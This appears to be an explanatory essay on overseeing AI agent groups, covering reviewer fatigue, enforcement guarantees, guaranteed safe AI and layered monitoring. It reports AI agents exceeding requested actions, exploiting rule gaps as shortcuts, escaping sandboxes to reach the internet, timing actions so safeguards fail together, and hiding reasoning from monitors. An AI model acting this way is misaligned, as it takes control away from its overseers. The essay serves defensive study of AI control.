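Some requests are hard for even an alert reviewer to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, where approval authorises whatever code the file contains. The paper also links user review to 105 of 290 incident reports, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval. In a group, the information a reviewer needs may be in another agent's actions, as with the five payments to one supplier.

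Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action, while others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

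Standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions that participants blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. A person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under standing rules.

### When hundreds of agents ask at once

Suppose 300 agents request approval at once, and each pauses until it gets an answer. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request needs two and a half hours for all of them. To finish within five minutes, the company would need 30 reviewers, or one reviewer who spends one second on each request. A long wait can also make an approval out of date. If the price has changed in the meantime, the monitor has to check the action again before it runs.

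Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. After ℓ requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and down to 20% by the 65th. In a queue of 300, most requests would therefore get the least reliable review.

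The simulation used 125 programming actions, many deliberately hard to judge. With C = 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% that an automatic check rated riskiest let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions skipped review. An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding a harmful request among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a policy that sent most of them to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. These results follow from the assumed formula, which Turan did not fit to real reviewers.

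Operators can reduce the load on human reviewers by asking for approval only when an action would cross a sandbox boundary, an approach that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in existing products. They can also limit how many requests each reviewer receives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers when requests exceed that limit. It also recommends slipping known bad requests into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

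## What must be true for these guarantees to hold, and who disputes that it is?

A guarantee can fail even if every program around the agents works perfectly. A reviewer might approve a dangerous command, a rule might be incomplete, there might be an unplanned route to the internet, or the model of the world might be wrong. Each of these failures breaks a premise of the same general argument.

### The argument in five premises

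Let φ be the property that the enforcer imposes. The argument has five premises:

1. The property captures the harm. Any trace that satisfies φ is free of the harm that people want to prevent.
2. The facts are right. The model includes everything that can really happen, and the information the enforcer uses is true.
3. Mediation is complete. Every relevant action passes through the enforcer before it takes effect.
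4. The enforcer is sound. It works correctly, and the agents cannot alter it.
5. A safe alternative always exists. The enforcer has at least one option at every moment from which it can keep φ satisfied.

It follows that the harm does not happen, whatever policies π₁, …, πₙ the agents follow. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. A false premise removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause harm, because the agents may never attempt the harmful action.

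The payment cap shows how much the guarantee's value depends on the property being enforced. Suppose the company assesses its purchasing agents on the discounts they obtain. A supplier offers a large discount for payment in advance, and an agent sends it 10,000 a day for 30 days. The supplier then goes bankrupt. The gate checked every payment correctly and the daily total never exceeded the cap, but the company has lost 300,000.

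FORGE has the same limit. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude from its guarantee any policy that lets agents compromise the monitor, for example by editing its rules.

| Premise | Shields | Permission checks | Sandboxes | Protocols | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The property captures the harm | someone has listed the unsafe states | the rules cover the harmful tool calls | the harm requires a forbidden file or destination | the harm requires an invalid message | the harm leaves a pattern that the rules penalise |
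| The facts are right | the model contains every possible transition | the record of events and identities is correct | engineers know every route out | reports of outside events are true | estimates of gains and detection rates are correct |
| Mediation is complete | every agent's actions pass through a shield | no tool or connection bypasses the check | no program runs outside the limits | the harmful act needs the institution's acceptance | the operator can observe the conduct and collect the penalty |
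| The enforcer is sound | shield and sensors | wrappers, event record and policy engine | operating system, proxy and shared services | mediator or controllers | detector, records and collection of fines |
| A safe alternative exists | the system starts in the winning region | refusing the call is safe | denying access is safe | ignoring the message is safe | agents can do better by complying |

For penalties, the argument also needs the agents to respond to losses.

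### Does enforcement only move the burden of proof?

The central objection to enforcement is that it moves the burden of proof from the agent to the property and the model of the world. To verify that an agent satisfies a property, engineers need to specify the property, model the agent's surroundings and analyze its policy. To enforce the property, they analyze the enforcer instead of the policy, but they still need the property and usually some form of the model. If the property and the model were the hard part, engineers have gained little.

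For the payment cap, φ is one line of arithmetic and M is little more than a counter and a clock. The language model is far too complex to analyse, so enforcing the cap without analysing it saves most of the work. For a rule such as "never give harmful advice", most of the work is in writing φ and M, which enforcement still requires. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed model. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would avoid this, but would require a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs.

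On their scale of safety specifications, hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. Engineers can sometimes avoid the hardest definitions by describing the whole system instead of its parts. For example, they can define safety for a self-driving car even if they cannot formally define correct object recognition for its camera software. Likewise, they can specify the payment cap without defining a good purchasing decision.

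Supporters of enforcement can reply that E is usually much simpler than π. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays it well. A monitor that rejects illegal moves needs only the rules. The trusted base can also stay in place when a company replaces its agents, so the work put into it is spread over many models.

Engineers can test the trusted base and sometimes prove parts of it correct. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, cites seL4, a formally verified operating system core, as an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She acknowledges that such proofs have taken a lot of manual work.

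However, a trusted base may become less trustworthy without changing, because a more capable model can find a flaw that earlier models missed, as OpenAI's agents did in the package service. A correct proof remains valid within its assumptions, but engineers who have relied on tests need to repeat them with stronger attackers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes, or contact agents they should be isolated from.

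### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a model that may be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step. A policy that provably satisfies the property in the model then satisfies it in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.01%, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps. If 20 agents each take 1,000 steps, and every step carries the same risk, the bound falls to about 14%. The true probability may be higher, because an error in the model does not always lead to a violation. But an agent that looks for situations the model leaves out can make ε much larger than ordinary use would suggest.

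A model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it includes everything that can happen. It may also include things that cannot happen, which Ammann calls a "sound overapproximation". For instance, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true and useful even though it gives no exact value. The drawback is that a shield may block actions unnecessarily, as the wet-road shield did when it kept its vehicle parked.

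Another approach, described in *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), is to learn the model during operation. A program records an agent's actions and estimates how likely each outcome is. It can then calculate, for example, the probability that a programming agent will fix a bug. Developers still have to define the possible states by hand. The program cannot prove anything about behaviour it has not observed, so it offers only a forecast for one agent's policy.

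### Why capable agents find what a rule leaves out

If a rule fails to prohibit some harmful actions, agents that search harder are more likely to find them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 permitted plans is a harmful shortcut that scores higher than any honest plan. The more random plans an agent compares, the more likely it is to come across at least one shortcut.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a harmful shortcut |
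|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

An agent can cause harm just by picking the plan with the highest score, even if harm isn't its goal. Blocking known shortcuts still leaves those that nobody has anticipated. If the task is impossible by honest means, any plan that receives a passing score must be a shortcut. A group can also search more plans than one agent and share what it finds, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did.

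Dalrymple and colleagues relate the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A rule may track harm well in normal situations but fail when a capable system optimises against it. They therefore want safety specifications that an agent can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. In an enforced system, however, the task still creates pressure to keep optimising. The purchasing agent still gets credit for every discount, even though it gains nothing by staying far below the cap.

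OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model after it failed, during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had not covered. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so not every failure came from searching for shortcuts.

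OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions. These measures can catch similar failures, but the list of harms may still be incomplete.

An agent that causes harm through permitted actions resembles an employee who misuses legitimate access. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) draws on research into such insider threats and on AI control, which seeks to keep systems safe even if a model deliberately tries to subvert them.

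### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of approaches with three components "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the AI meets the specification in that model. The verifier may check the AI before deployment or its outputs as it runs, so the family includes both verification and enforcement. A guarantee can be a proof that a violation is impossible in the model, or an upper limit on its probability.

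Dalrymple and colleagues start from the standards for aircraft and nuclear power plants, which require developers to show that what they build is safe. They agree with Anderson that tests cannot prove security, and add that an AI may recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare this situation with early bridge building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

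They also value explicit assumptions. If a developer publishes the property and the model, regulators and the public can challenge them. Outsiders can't get a comparable list of assumptions from a trained model's behaviour.

### What do the critics dispute?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes and answers, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof covers only a model of the world. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander proved properties of its onboard software, but not that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software from running. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of real behaviour over short periods.

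Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that an approximate model can support a useful guarantee. A guarantee that covers only a short period can also be enough if a backup controller is ready to take over. In the Black-Box Simplex design, for example, the check only needs to establish that the system will remain recoverable over the next few steps.

The two sides disagree most about biology and people. Dickson doubts that anyone will build a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make a dangerous virus, because predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes a stricter but simpler test of whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers such biological proofs far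 beyond current science and notes that researchers do not know what all human DNA does.

Ammann does not claim that the approach can make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It is better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and software. But she also presents it as a way to use AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A reader commenting on her post asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology.

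One possible answer is to restrict what the AI can communicate. If a checker releases an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This would leave almost no room for the signals that sellers can hide in the digits of their bids. But few tasks have a single provable answer, and the same reader asks what share of economically valuable work would qualify.

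Another commenter calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. The commenter supports monitoring for anomalies but argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The second objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking during operation for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if it is.

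Much of this dispute does not arise for groups of software agents. Hatfield-Dodds also supports formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. A payment cap or a list of permitted connections needs no model of the human body or mind, but a rule against manipulating customers would need one, and neither side offers a convincing way to build it.

### From one guarantee to a combined safety case

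2026 proposals for enforcement kernels and runtime contracts place much of the responsibility on software around the agent instead of on its training. A runtime contract can block dangerous actions and require evidence of useful ones. For instance, it might stop a coding agent from marking a task as finished without a record of passed tests. This can expose false claims of success, but somebody still has to define which evidence is enough.

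A safety case can combine enforcement with evidence about the agent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. They are built around alignment training, containment and monitoring, and they cover training but not deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

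The three safeguards can support different premises of the enforcement argument. Alignment training should make agents less likely to pursue harms that the property omits. Containment limits what agents can reach if they pursue such harms. Monitoring can reveal that an action bypassed the enforcer or that the model was wrong.

A safety case that also relies on alignment training can address more kinds of harm, but part of it again depends on how a particular model behaves.

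OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls become more important during deployment, as models gain access and can do more harm through permitted actions.

### When do several layers multiply protection?

If a harm requires every layer to fail, and the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the case of two components that each fail with a probability of at most 1/n, so that both fail with a probability of at most 1/n². Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss

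0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Now suppose a shared cause defeats all the layers with probability c, and they otherwise fail independently with probability p. The chance that all k layers fail is

c + (1 − c)pᵏ.

The table uses p = 10% and compares independent layers with layers that have a 2% shared cause.

| Number of layers | No shared cause | Shared cause with a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
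| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

While the shared cause remains, adding layers cannot reduce the risk below 2%. Removing the cause would reduce the risk far more than adding a fourth layer.

An omission in the property can be such a cause. If a permission check and a monitor enforce only the daily payment cap, both will accept the advance payments to the failing supplier. The layers may also depend on the same false identity record, use copies of the same judge model, or run on a machine that the agents have taken over.

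A capable agent can also make failures coincide. Even if two layers fail independently under ordinary faults, an agent that can test both may wait until neither would stop it. Failure rates measured in normal operation would then underestimate the risk.

Training can weaken a monitor in a similar way. If automated graders penalise suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide that reasoning instead of changing its actions, which makes a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI therefore recommends keeping models' step-by-step reasoning away from automated graders. OpenAI also wants developers to store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, so that an agent that escapes cannot erase them.

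Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitor that inspects a model's internal activity at every token the model produces. Automated investigators then examine possible problems using the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

In September 2026, this kind of monitoring caught a containment failure in which a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The error had opened the network boundary but had not disabled the monitor, which was a second layer of protection.

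OpenAI has also built a control that can stop model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each workload having a working stop switch. But someone or something must first give the command, and an agent that acts once a second could take 1,080 actions in the 18 minutes before a person starts reviewing an alert.
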